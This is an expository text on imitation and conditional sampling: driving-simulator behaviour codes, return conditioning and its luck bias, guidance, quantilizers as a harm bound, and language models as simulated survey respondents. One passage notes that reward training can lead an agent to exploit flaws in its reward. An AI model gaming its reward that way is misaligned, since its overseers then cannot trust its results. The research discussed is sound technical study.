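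### Behaviour codes

Traffic recordings aren't labelled with the kind of person driving, so researchers infer a code for each driver. During training, an encoder network turns the whole recorded trip into a short code, and the policy learns to reproduce the trip from that code. When the simulator runs, there is no recorded future to encode, so the program draws a code at random, with the same frequencies as in training.

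The code can capture more than the driver's character. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traffic light that is red half the time. The encoder's input includes what the driver did, so the code can record "go" or "stop". The policy can then reproduce every recorded trip by following the code and ignoring the light. With random codes, such an agent disobeys the light half the time. If the code instead records only whether the driver is paying attention, the agent disobeys the light exactly as often as people do.

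The code should therefore contain the driver's own choices but not the events the driver reacted to. This is hard to ensure by hand. Even a destination taken from the recording can reveal how long a light stayed red, because a driver who had to wait got less far. To address this, Igl and colleagues also train the policy on randomly drawn codes and penalise runs that a second network can distinguish from recordings. In tests on an artificial problem and on Waymo's driving data, this brought the distribution of behaviour closer to people's without making the agents worse at their tasks.

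*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses codes that a person can read and set. Each driver gets four numbers, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration, based on penalties added up over the recorded trip, plus some random noise. Everyone gets a good safety score on a quiet motorway, so the method subtracts the average for the type of scene. This removes some of the outside influence that Igl and colleagues warn about, but events that vary within a type of scene, such as another car pulling out, could still affect the code.

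A user can set one number and leave the rest open. The speed number rewards slower driving, and an early version of the model responded to it six times as strongly as the final version, mostly by stopping. In the early version, 76% of the vehicles given this setting stalled, and average speed fell to 61% of the recorded average, compared with 95% in the final version. A strong response to a setting is therefore poor evidence that the agent is imitating people who fit it.

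This control seems to reduce realism somewhat. The model scored 0.7145 in the Waymo contest, while the leading models, which lack this control, scored about 0.785.

### Requests outside the records

Suppose the records include hurried drivers on motorways and cautious drivers in towns, but no hurried drivers in towns. The records then don't show how often a hurried town driver overtakes a bus. The policy will still give a probability, but that probability depends on how the network happens to generalise.

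The same applies to extreme requests. Lu and colleagues usually set a code one standard deviation above average. When they raised it to five standard deviations, the response on speed rose only from 8.2 to 14.1, the response on staying on the road fell from 0.61 to 0.42, and more vehicles stalled.

Goals can fall outside the records in less obvious ways. In *DynaGuide*, Du and Song (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to reach the situation shown in a picture, such as an open drawer. The arm succeeded almost every time with pictures taken at the end of real demonstrations. When the pictures instead showed the drawer open but everything else, including the arm, in a random position, success fell below 10% on average, although a person would see the same goal in both kinds of picture.

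Their own method steers the policy from outside instead of giving it a goal. A separate model predicts where an action will lead, and the program nudges the action towards outcomes that resemble the goal pictures. With the randomised pictures, this succeeded 5.4 times as often. Even after the researchers had removed 99% of the examples of turning on a switch from the policy's training data, the steered arm turned it on in 40% of attempts. Steering can therefore bring out rare behaviour, which is useful for getting a task done, but the arm's behaviour then no longer reflects how often its demonstrators did something.

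### What a high return selects

Designers can also condition on how well a run turned out, as measured by its return. The return is the total reward earned, such as points in a game. The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a network that learns to predict the next action from recent events and the return still to come. A designer enters a target return, and the program subtracts rewards from it as the agent earns them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as close to conditional imitation, with the same dependence on what the records cover.

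Bayes' rule shows what such a policy learns. If people choose action $a$ with probability $p(a)$, and the action leads to return $r$ with probability $p(r \mid a)$, then

$$p(a \mid r) = \frac{p(a)\,p(r \mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(r \mid b)}.$$

The rule favours actions that often led to exactly this return, whatever else they led to. Suppose nine in ten demonstrators take a sure 5, and one in ten gambles for 10 with a 20% chance of winning and otherwise gets nothing. Conditioned on a return of 10, the probability of gambling is

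$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0} = 1.$$

The agent always gambles and earns 2 on average, while the demonstrators average $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 2 = 4.7$. An agent conditioned on a return of 0 would also always gamble, because only gamblers get that return.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that more data doesn't fix this. In one of their tests, a safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 1 half the time but averages a loss of 2.5 overall. If demonstrators choose the two equally often, a third of the runs that earn 1 are gambles. An agent conditioned on earning 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and loses 0.17 on average. The fault had gone largely unnoticed because most standard tests involve little or no chance, so repeating the actions that once earned a return will earn it again.

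*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general effect as choosing actions whose results have a high upper tail rather than a high average. A target higher than any in the records is worse, because training then doesn't constrain what the policy does.

### Removing luck from the condition

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably reach its target exactly when knowing the target doesn't make the world's response to the agent's actions any easier to predict. A return of 10 fails this test, because anyone who knows that a gambler ended with 10 also knows that the gamble paid off.

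Their method, ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of its group, and the policy conditions on that average. A network sorts the runs into groups, and training penalises any grouping that helps a second network predict chance events. In the gambling example, the groups would be "took the sure 5", with an average of 5, and "gambled", with an average of 2. Neither group averages 10, so training no longer links a request for 10 with gambling.

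In a simplified version of the number puzzle *2048*, ordinary return conditioning reached the winning tile 57% of the time and ESPER 81%. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million steps didn't improve ordinary conditioning. However, ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the world responds, and its results depend on the grouping it produces. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) instead proposes aligning the target returns with learned estimates of how good each action is.

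A chess rating is similar to what ESPER constructs, because it averages over many games and most of the luck cancels out. Conditioning on a rating of 2000 is therefore safer than conditioning on winning a particular game, which partly selects for moves that work only if the opponent makes a mistake.

Changing what counts as success can also remove the bias. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) suggests scaling returns to between 0 and 1 and labelling each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. A run that returns 5 out of 10 is then labelled a success half the time. The table compares this with other conditions in the gambling example.

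| Condition | Share of runs that gamble | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (the demonstrators) | 10% | 4.70 |
| Return of 10 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Return of at least 5 | 2.2% | 4.93 |
| Success, with probability return/10 | 4.3% | 4.87 |
| Group average of 5 | 0% | 5.00 |

Russo proves that conditioning on success labelled this way never lowers the average return. At each decision, the relative gain equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean. In the example, this is $0.0081/0.47^2$, or 3.7%, which raises the average from 4.70 to 4.87. The gain can be tiny. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

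A threshold can do better than this, as the row for a return of at least 5 shows. In Russo's example with 100 actions, moderately high thresholds gave larger gains because they separated good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. But very high thresholds selected volatile actions with poor averages and did worse than no conditioning at all.

Every condition in the table moves the agent away from its demonstrators, even those that raise the return. The effect builds up if developers repeat the process, as they do when they train a language model on its own successful answers. With Russo's labels, each round multiplies the odds of gambling by 0.4. After five rounds, the agent gambles in about one run in 880, although one demonstrator in ten gambles.

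### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators often strengthen a condition by a method called classifier-free guidance, and some diffusion policies for robots use it too. The network learns to predict noise both with the condition and without it. At each denoising step, the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\hat z = (1+w)\,\hat z_{\text{with}} - w\,\hat z_{\text{without}},$$

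where $w$ sets the strength and $w = 0$ is ordinary conditional sampling. For a condition $c$, this roughly amounts to sampling from a distribution proportional to

$$\frac{p(a \mid c)^{1+w}}{p(a)^{w}} \;\propto\; p(a \mid c)\,p(c \mid a)^{w}.$$

The two sides agree by Bayes' rule. The extra factor $p(c \mid a)^w$ favours actions distinctive of the condition, which may not be the actions people usually take under it. Suppose reaching for the stove makes up 10% of actions under the condition but only 2% of actions overall. If there is just one alternative, guidance with $w = 1$ raises the probability of reaching for the stove to 38%, and $w = 4$ raises it to 99%.

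Pearce and colleagues tested guidance on the simulated kitchen, conditioning on the current observation. They recorded which task the agent did first and how often it completed four tasks.

| Guidance strength $w$ | Microwave first | Kettle first | Burner first | Other or failure | Completed four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 30% | 7% | 1% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 57% | 30% | 13% | 0% | 0.61 |
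| 4 | 53% | 28% | 17% | 2% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 24% | 27% | 25% | 26% | 0.08 |
| People | 58% | 32% | 10% | 0% | – |

Strong guidance raised the share of runs that began with the burner from 7% to 25%, although only 10% of people begin there, and the agent completed almost none of the tasks. Mild guidance did no clear harm. At $w = 1$, the agent's choice of first task was slightly closer to people's than without guidance, but the difference could be due to chance.

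Guidance can help when the condition describes a good result. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, guiding a policy towards better actions raises its expected return or leaves it unchanged, and that a designer can set the strength of the guidance after training. This is consistent with the kitchen result, because actions distinctive of success are usually good, while there is no reason to expect actions distinctive of a particular view of the kitchen to be good or common.

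According to *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies* (2026), the guidance term can also become very large late in denoising if none of the policy's likely actions fits the condition. The paper's method therefore switches guidance off for the last few steps.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can move from its demonstrators in pursuit of a high score. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in the paper *Quantilizers*, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies it to agents whose reward signal may be wrong. It works as follows:

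1. Start from a distribution $p$ over courses of action, such as an imitation policy.
2. Rank the courses of action by their expected score.
3. Keep the best ones until they make up a fraction $q$ of the probability.
4. Sample from those in proportion to their original probabilities.

When $q = 1$ this is plain sampling, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes maximisation. The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers ties at the cut-off, where the agent keeps only as much probability as it needs to reach $q$.

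The appeal of the method is a bound on harm. The agent chooses each course of action $x$ with a probability $\pi(x)$ of either zero, $p(x)/q$, or something in between at the cut-off, so $\pi(x) \le p(x)/q$. If $c(x) \ge 0$ is the harm that $x$ does, then

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x p(x)\,c(x).$$

Expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times what it would be under plain sampling. With $q = 0.01$, a disaster that people cause once in a million runs can happen at most once in 10,000 runs. The proof holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful and the score is inaccurate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. It also points out that someone still has to estimate the expected harm and choose an acceptable level of risk.

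Errors in the imitation policy weaken the bound. If the policy is within total variation distance $\delta$ of human behaviour, something people do with probability $p$ can happen with probability up to $(p+\delta)/q$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $q = 0.01$, the bound can't rule out a 10% chance of disaster. The bound also applies only if the agent selects among whole courses of action. If it instead keeps the better half of the options at each of twenty steps, the factor multiplying $p$ can grow to $2^{20}$, about a million.

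A quantilizer with a small $q$ does things that people sometimes do, but at different frequencies. Suppose every office worker pauses in 10% of minutes, or six times an hour on average. If a quantilizer ranks their hours by work done and samples from the top 1%, it works without a pause in 18% of hours and pauses once in the other 82%.

Ordinary conditioning has a similar bound when the agent's actions alone determine the outcome, as in writing text. If an event has probability $q$, conditioning on it multiplies the probability of any output by at most $1/q$. The bound can fail when random events partway through a run also affect the outcome. Suppose half of all trips meet a traffic jam. Without a jam everyone arrives on time, and in a jam one driver in a thousand still does, by driving along the pavement. An agent that conditions on punctuality at every step still meets jams on half its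 trips, and it drives along the pavement every time, a thousand times as often as people do. The bound would allow the rate to increase by a factor of at most about two, because about half of all trips arrive on time.

Russo's guarantee holds here, because the agent's rate of arriving on time rises from 50% to 100%. The guarantee doesn't cover harms that the definition of success leaves out. Most punctual drivers in the records were lucky, and as Russo notes, a policy that copies their actions can't re-create their luck.

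### Is conditional sampling a kind of maximisation?

Alignment researchers disagree about whether sampling from a conditional distribution is safer than searching for the highest score. Those who think the two are nearly equivalent point out that conditioning is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. Let $E$ be the desired event and let $\pi$ be any distribution that makes it certain. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from the original policy $p$ is then

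$$D(\pi \,\|\, p) = D\big(\pi \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid E)\big) + \log_2 \frac{1}{p(E)}.$$

Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi$ is the conditional distribution. Conditioning therefore makes the event certain while departing from $p$ as little as possible. That departure equals the event's surprisal, which is 1 bit for an event that happens half the time and about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million event. The penalised search used in chess solves a version of the same problem in which good results are rewarded rather than required.

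This optimisation chooses a whole distribution, while a search chooses a single output, so penalising a distribution's divergence doesn't have the same effect as penalising a single output's low probability. Suppose a designer wants a friendly reply to a complaint and has a program that scores friendliness. Sampling five replies and sending the friendliest gives something a person might have written. Searching all possible replies for the best combination of friendliness and probability could return a page of thank-yous, because repetitive text can be more probable than any particular sensible reply.

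This reply is right about common conditions, but its force weakens as the condition gets rarer. Suppose a fraction $g$ of the policy's outputs really meet the condition, and the program that checks them wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the rest. The share of accepted outputs that are genuine is

$$\frac{g}{g + f(1-g)}.$$

If the check's false-positive rate $f$ is one in 10,000, then 99.9% of the outputs it accepts meet the condition when a tenth of all outputs do, but only 1% when one in a million does. Conditioning on something very rare therefore mostly selects outputs that pass because the check is flawed, just as maximisation does. The safety of conditional sampling depends on asking for things that people do fairly often, which also keeps it closest to typical behaviour.

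### Demonstrators who know more than the agent

Sometimes the missing condition is something the demonstrators knew. Suppose customer-service staff look up each parcel on a screen before telling the customer when it will arrive, so they seldom say "I don't know", but the records contain only the conversation. If the five weekdays are equally common, a policy trained on these conversations gives each a probability of 20%. An agent that samples from this policy names a day without expressing doubt and is wrong 80% of the time.

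Formally, if $k$ is what the demonstrator knew and $h$ is what the agent can see, the policy learns

$$p(a \mid h) = \sum_k p(k \mid h)\,p(a \mid h, k).$$

Sampling from this policy is the same as guessing $k$ and then acting like someone who had looked it up. Better training doesn't help, because the policy already predicts the conversations as well as anyone could without seeing the screen. A greedy agent would be just as overconfident. The opposite mismatch, where the agent knows more than its demonstrators, is usually less harmful. The agent keeps asking questions it could already answer.

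A test for this fault has to check the agent's answers against the facts about the parcels. Comparing the agent's conversations with the staff's wouldn't reveal the fault, because the words have the right distribution and only their relation to the parcels differs. Training for reward can teach the agent to ask or to admit uncertainty, since wrong guesses reduce its reward, but it also encourages the agent to exploit any flaw in the reward.

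The agent can then treat its own guess as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An imitator that doesn't know picks each box half the time. But the chosen box always held the prize in the demonstrator's records, so once the imitator has chosen, its model predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. In the same way, an agent that has just said "Tuesday" may advise the customer to plan around a Tuesday delivery.

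The correction is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which have effects but are not evidence of hidden facts. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $o$ is what the agent observes after action $a$, its belief should be

$$p(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto p(\theta)\,p(o \mid \theta, a),$$

without the factor $p(a \mid \theta)$ that would apply if an informed demonstrator had chosen $a$. Ortega and colleagues report that an agent which updates this way converges on the expert's behaviour under broad conditions, because it learns from the results of its actions. To apply the correction, a designer has to know which hidden facts influenced the demonstrators. The problem matters less when the agent's observations already reveal those facts.

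Applying this correction to everything would bring back the problem of the junctions. An agent that did not use its earlier turns to infer whom it was imitating would choose independently at each junction, and would match a real driver in only 2 of 1,024 runs. The agent should be able to learn from its past actions which character it has adopted, but not where the prize is. A designer can separate these two inferences by sampling the character once at the start and letting only observations change the agent's beliefs about the world.

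## Language models standing in for people

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, so with a suitable prompt it can answer a survey question or complain about a late parcel much as a person would. Researchers and companies use such models as survey respondents, experimental subjects, test visitors to websites, and customers in tests of AI assistants. Using them as survey respondents is called silicon sampling. A program describes a persona to the model, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, asks a question and records one answer. It then repeats this with many other personas.

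Using language models to stand in for people relies on plain sampling, because each answer should be a random draw from what people like the persona would say. But most of these models are assistants, which developers make by further training, or tuning, a model pretrained only to predict text. Tuning changes the model's probabilities, so plain sampling reproduces the assistant's distribution of answers instead of people's.

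### How tuning narrows the answers

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, it answered A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

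People are also bad at producing random numbers, so a survey is a more relevant test. The researchers asked the same persona the same question 50 times, for 100 combinations of question and persona. In 57 of the 100, the model gave the same answer every time. Although one real person might well do that, each persona consisted of only six traits (race, sex, age, education, income and party) and so stood for many people who disagree with one another.

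Two groups tracked the loss of variety through the stages of tuning. Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance between a model's answers and five distributions it was prompted to sample from, such as a fair coin flip. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured how much a model's continuations of the same poem differed in meaning.

| Stage | Distance from the requested distribution (OLMo-2) | Variety of poems (Tulu 3, 70B) |
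|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.236 | 45.4% |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 | 20.8% |
| After preference tuning | 0.411 | 10.8% |
| After rewards for checkably correct answers | 0.442 | – |

Preference tuning, which trains a model on raters' choices between answers, is only part of the cause. Training on example answers had already removed more than half of the variety in the poems before preference tuning roughly halved what remained. A Mistral model whose developers describe no preference stage also moved further from the requested distributions, with its distance rising from 0.20 to 0.45. The amount of training doesn't seem to matter in itself, since a Qwen model trained on trillions of extra tokens without instructions was no worse at sampling than the original.

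### Raters prefer familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the narrowing to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters score text this way, the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is roughly

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_0(y \mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness, $p_0$ is the pretrained model's probability and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for familiar text. The researchers call this preference typicality bias.

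They tested for it in HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was $0.57 \pm 0.07$ using probabilities from one pretrained model and $0.65 \pm 0.07$ using probabilities from another.

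Preference tuning usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, with a strength $\beta$. This is the same problem as the penalised search in chess, and its solution is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Among equally useful responses, only the first factor matters. Since $\gamma$ is greater than 1, tuning acts on them like a temperature below 1. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two equally good answers, and the pretrained model matches them. With $\gamma = 7.26$, the tuned model splits 95 to 5. Collecting more ratings wouldn't correct this, because the ratings contain the bias.

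The test supports the first step of this argument better than the last. Even when responses were equally correct, raters may have preferred the more probable one because it was clearer. The test also used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the response, so we can't use 0.57 in the formula to predict how much a real model narrows.

The evidence so far weakly suggests that replacing human raters with tuned models does little to compound the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that tuning makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

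### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the split

If people split 60 to 40 and the model 95 to 5, we can look for the temperature that restores the human odds. The model's odds are 19 to 1 and people's are 1.5 to 1, so we need $19^{1/\tau} = 1.5$, which gives

$$\tau = \frac{\ln 19}{\ln 1.5} \approx 7.3.$$

This works only if the two answers are the only options. A language model can also choose any of perhaps 100,000 other tokens. Suppose each of these has a probability of one in a billion, so that together they come up once in 10,000 draws. At a temperature of 7.3, each becomes about a tenth as likely as the less common answer. Because there are 100,000 of them, the model then gives one of the two real answers about three times in 10,000 draws and nonsense the rest of the time.

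A high temperature can do harm because it does not exactly reverse tuning. It would if tuning had only raised every probability to the same power, but tuning also rewards usefulness, and it acts on whole responses, while temperature acts on one token at a time.

A program can exclude the nonsense by allowing only the listed answers, but one temperature still can't correct a whole survey. On another question, people might split 80 to 20 and the model again 95 to 5, which requires a temperature of 2.1. If the model gives 95% to an answer that only 40% of people choose, no temperature can correct the split, because raising it only moves the split towards 50 to 50.

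The distortion can be much larger than in this example. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the second. Restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the software's maximum is 2. In their survey test, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced the distance from real answers by only 0.015.

### Where tuning helps

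Pretrained models keep more variety, but they are harder to direct. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, measured the trade-off with 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas and gambles. For each question, a model predicts how a group's answers divide among the options. With human distribution $P$, prediction $Q$ and an even split $U$, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right),$$

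where TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even split scores 0. (In practice, the researchers divide by a dataset's average distance from an even split, which avoids extreme scores when people divide almost evenly.)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than guessing an even split across the answers. The best pretrained model scored 15.9. In a comparison of 13 pretrained models with their tuned versions, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered it where people were most divided. The two effects balanced when the entropy of people's answers was about 80% of the maximum, which for a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

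The researchers estimate that tuning raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow the instructions better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by reducing entropy. But the advantage of pretrained models on divided questions may be partly an artefact, because a model that knows little and spreads its probability broadly also comes close to people's answers when people are evenly divided.

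The researchers read a pretrained model's probabilities directly but asked a tuned model to write percentages, because this gave much better results. The scores for tuned models therefore don't show what happens under the usual procedure, in which a program collects one answer per persona.

### Personas and differences between groups

Personas add some variety, because different personas can get different answers. But most disagreement is within groups. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another, equally large group say yes. The variance of the answers divides into a part between the groups and a part within them:

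$$\underbrace{0.24}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.01}_{\text{between}} + \underbrace{0.23}_{\text{within}}.$$

Knowing someone's group accounts for only 4% of the variance. A persona that always gives the same answer leaves out the other 96%.

The same fault can exaggerate or erase differences between groups. The table shows how the sharpening that turned 60–40 into 95–5 changes the answers to two questions on which real groups differ by ten points.

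| | People: group A | People: group B | Model: group A | Model: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion is divided | 55% | 45% | 81% | 19% |
| Most people agree | 80% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Overall, using the models' answers for specific groups was less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, since different models sometimes distorted the same group's answers to the same question in different directions.

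In SimBench, asking for a specific group's answers instead of the whole population's lowered the scores of all five models tested. The average loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice and 5.0 for political groups, compared with 1.2 for men and women. These losses are close to a worst case, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most.

A digital twin is a model given detailed information about one real person, such as an interview transcript, which should leave it less to guess. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reviews two early projects. One gave a model interviews with more than 1,000 people and reached 85% relative accuracy on a standard US social survey. Relative accuracy is the twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own earlier answers. The other project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each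 of over 2,000 people. Its twins predicted 72% of further answers correctly, a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82% of the time.

Those figures are high, but the twins in Twin-2K-500 reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested. A twin can get most answers right and still miss how answers change when the situation changes, which is what an experiment measures.

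Later tests have been less encouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a report from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, concludes that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on another study in which twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on.

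### Asking the model to state a distribution

A tuned model can often state how people's answers divide even though it can't sample from that distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write out the target probabilities instead of giving one answer per call, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. That test only required the model to repeat or list numbers it already had. In a harder test, they compared four procedures with the real results for 100 Pew survey questions with five-point answer scales.

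| Procedure | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| One answer from each of 100 personas | 0.46 |
| The same, with personas matched to real respondents | 0.48 |
| One answer from each persona, with varied wording and order of options | 0.36 |
| One request for the whole distribution, without personas | 0.22 |

Choosing better personas didn't help, so the error came from how the model answered for them. Stating the distribution gave a smaller distance even on the 25 questions where it was least accurate (0.34 against 0.49). But a distance of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the answers would have to move to another option, which is still a large error for an opinion poll.

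Varying the wording is a compromise for users who need a separate answer from each persona. Nearly any extra spread would bring such uniform answers closer to people's, so the researchers checked whether the new variation made sense, and to some extent it did. The model got the direction of the gap between Democrats and Republicans right on 76% of questions, up from 64%. But the variation comes from changes to the questionnaire, so it is not guaranteed to match how much people with the same traits disagree.

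A program can instead ask the model for a distribution and do the random draw itself. With verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the program asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and can then pick one according to those probabilities. On the tuned version of Tulu 3, this raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, compared with 45.4% for the pretrained model. Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes scored 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93, so most of the benefit for jokes came from asking for several at once.

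More varied responses aren't necessarily closer to what people would say. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for the probabilities of naming each US state, its answer closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. People asked to name a state might answer quite differently. The method also lets users request only responses with a stated probability below some threshold, such as 10%. That suits a writer looking for ideas, but a simulated population should include the common responses too.

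If the model itself has to make the random choice, a checking step can reduce its bias. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a model decides in words whether to accept or reject each proposed coin flip, so that the accepted flips match the requested odds. This cut the error of Llama 3.1 70B by about two-thirds. If a program can call a random number generator, using one is simpler.

Stated distributions are also limited when a survey has several questions, because drawing each answer separately mixes the views of different people, as with the drivers at the ten junctions. To avoid this, the program would have to draw a person first and keep that identity for every question, which again requires good personas.

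### Fine-tuning on human behaviour

Training a model on records of what people did moves its probabilities towards theirs, because log loss is lowest when the two match. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the dataset, and that fine-tuning can reduce either error. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more varied when the examples are varied human behaviour, though it can make the model less varied when they are an assistant's polished answers.

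The best-known attempt is *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large dataset of people's choices in psychology experiments. SimBench tested it on other kinds of questions, where it scored 8.5, better than the pretrained model but about half the 16.6 of Llama's ordinary tuned version. Centaur kept the pretrained model's ability to represent divided opinion, while the ordinary version gained mostly on questions where people agree. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better simulator would need both strengths, but no model they tested had both.

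Centaur's developers also present it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes this on theoretical grounds, while accepting that the model predicts behaviour in the Psych-101 tests remarkably well. For simulation, the dispute matters mainly when someone applies the model to experiments unlike those in its training data, because a model that doesn't reproduce how people make choices may predict them less accurately there.

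Other developers have trained models to play the user in conversations with assistants. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, point out that assistants learn to write complete, well-organised and error-free messages, while real users phrase things in their own ways, leave out details and add them later. The team found that better assistants made worse simulated users. When a model trained to play the user replaced an assistant in that role, GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. This drop shows how much a test result can depend on which model plays the user, but it doesn't by itself prove that the trained model was more realistic, because a simulator that wrote gibberish would also lower the score.

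### Conversations and website visits

A small error in each choice can become a large one over a whole session. Suppose an online shop has four pages between the first click and a purchase, and 60% of visitors continue at each page while the rest leave. About 13% of visitors buy something. If a model sharpens that 60–40 split to 95–5, 81% of its simulated visitors buy. A shop relying on the simulation would expect about six times as many sales as it gets, and it would learn little about why people leave.

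Simulated users similarly inflate success rates in tests of AI assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style, and seldom frustrated or ambiguous. Assistants therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than people did.

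Simulated people can lose their individual traits over longer periods. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which simulated records of people's long-term digital activity converged towards an "average person" with a positive slant. This is worse than a lack of variety within each run, because it also reduces the differences between people.

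Stated distributions can also help in simulated conversations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues used recorded dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to the charity Save the Children. In 200 test dialogues, a model played the second person and was given the real participant's traits. At each turn it wrote several possible replies and gave each a probability, and the program picked one. The simulated donations were closer to the real distribution than when the model wrote only one reply. With this method, GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model fine-tuned on 739 of the dialogues. The simulated people also resisted and changed their minds more naturally, though their language was still more complex than that of real participants.

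In one of the two versions tested, the program ignored the model's estimates and picked among the replies with equal probability. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the estimates were accurate. Some of it may come from considering several replies.

### Do all models give the same answers?

When each model is too uniform, mixing several can restore variety only if the models differ from one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests.

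Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the main results of the original hivemind paper. Its leading example was that responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two clusters, but four kinds of analysis contradicted this. The original paper also used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline, although any two answers to the same question will have something in common. When the researchers allowed for this, a smaller effect remained. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, whereas the original paper had concluded that only changes to training would be adequate. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

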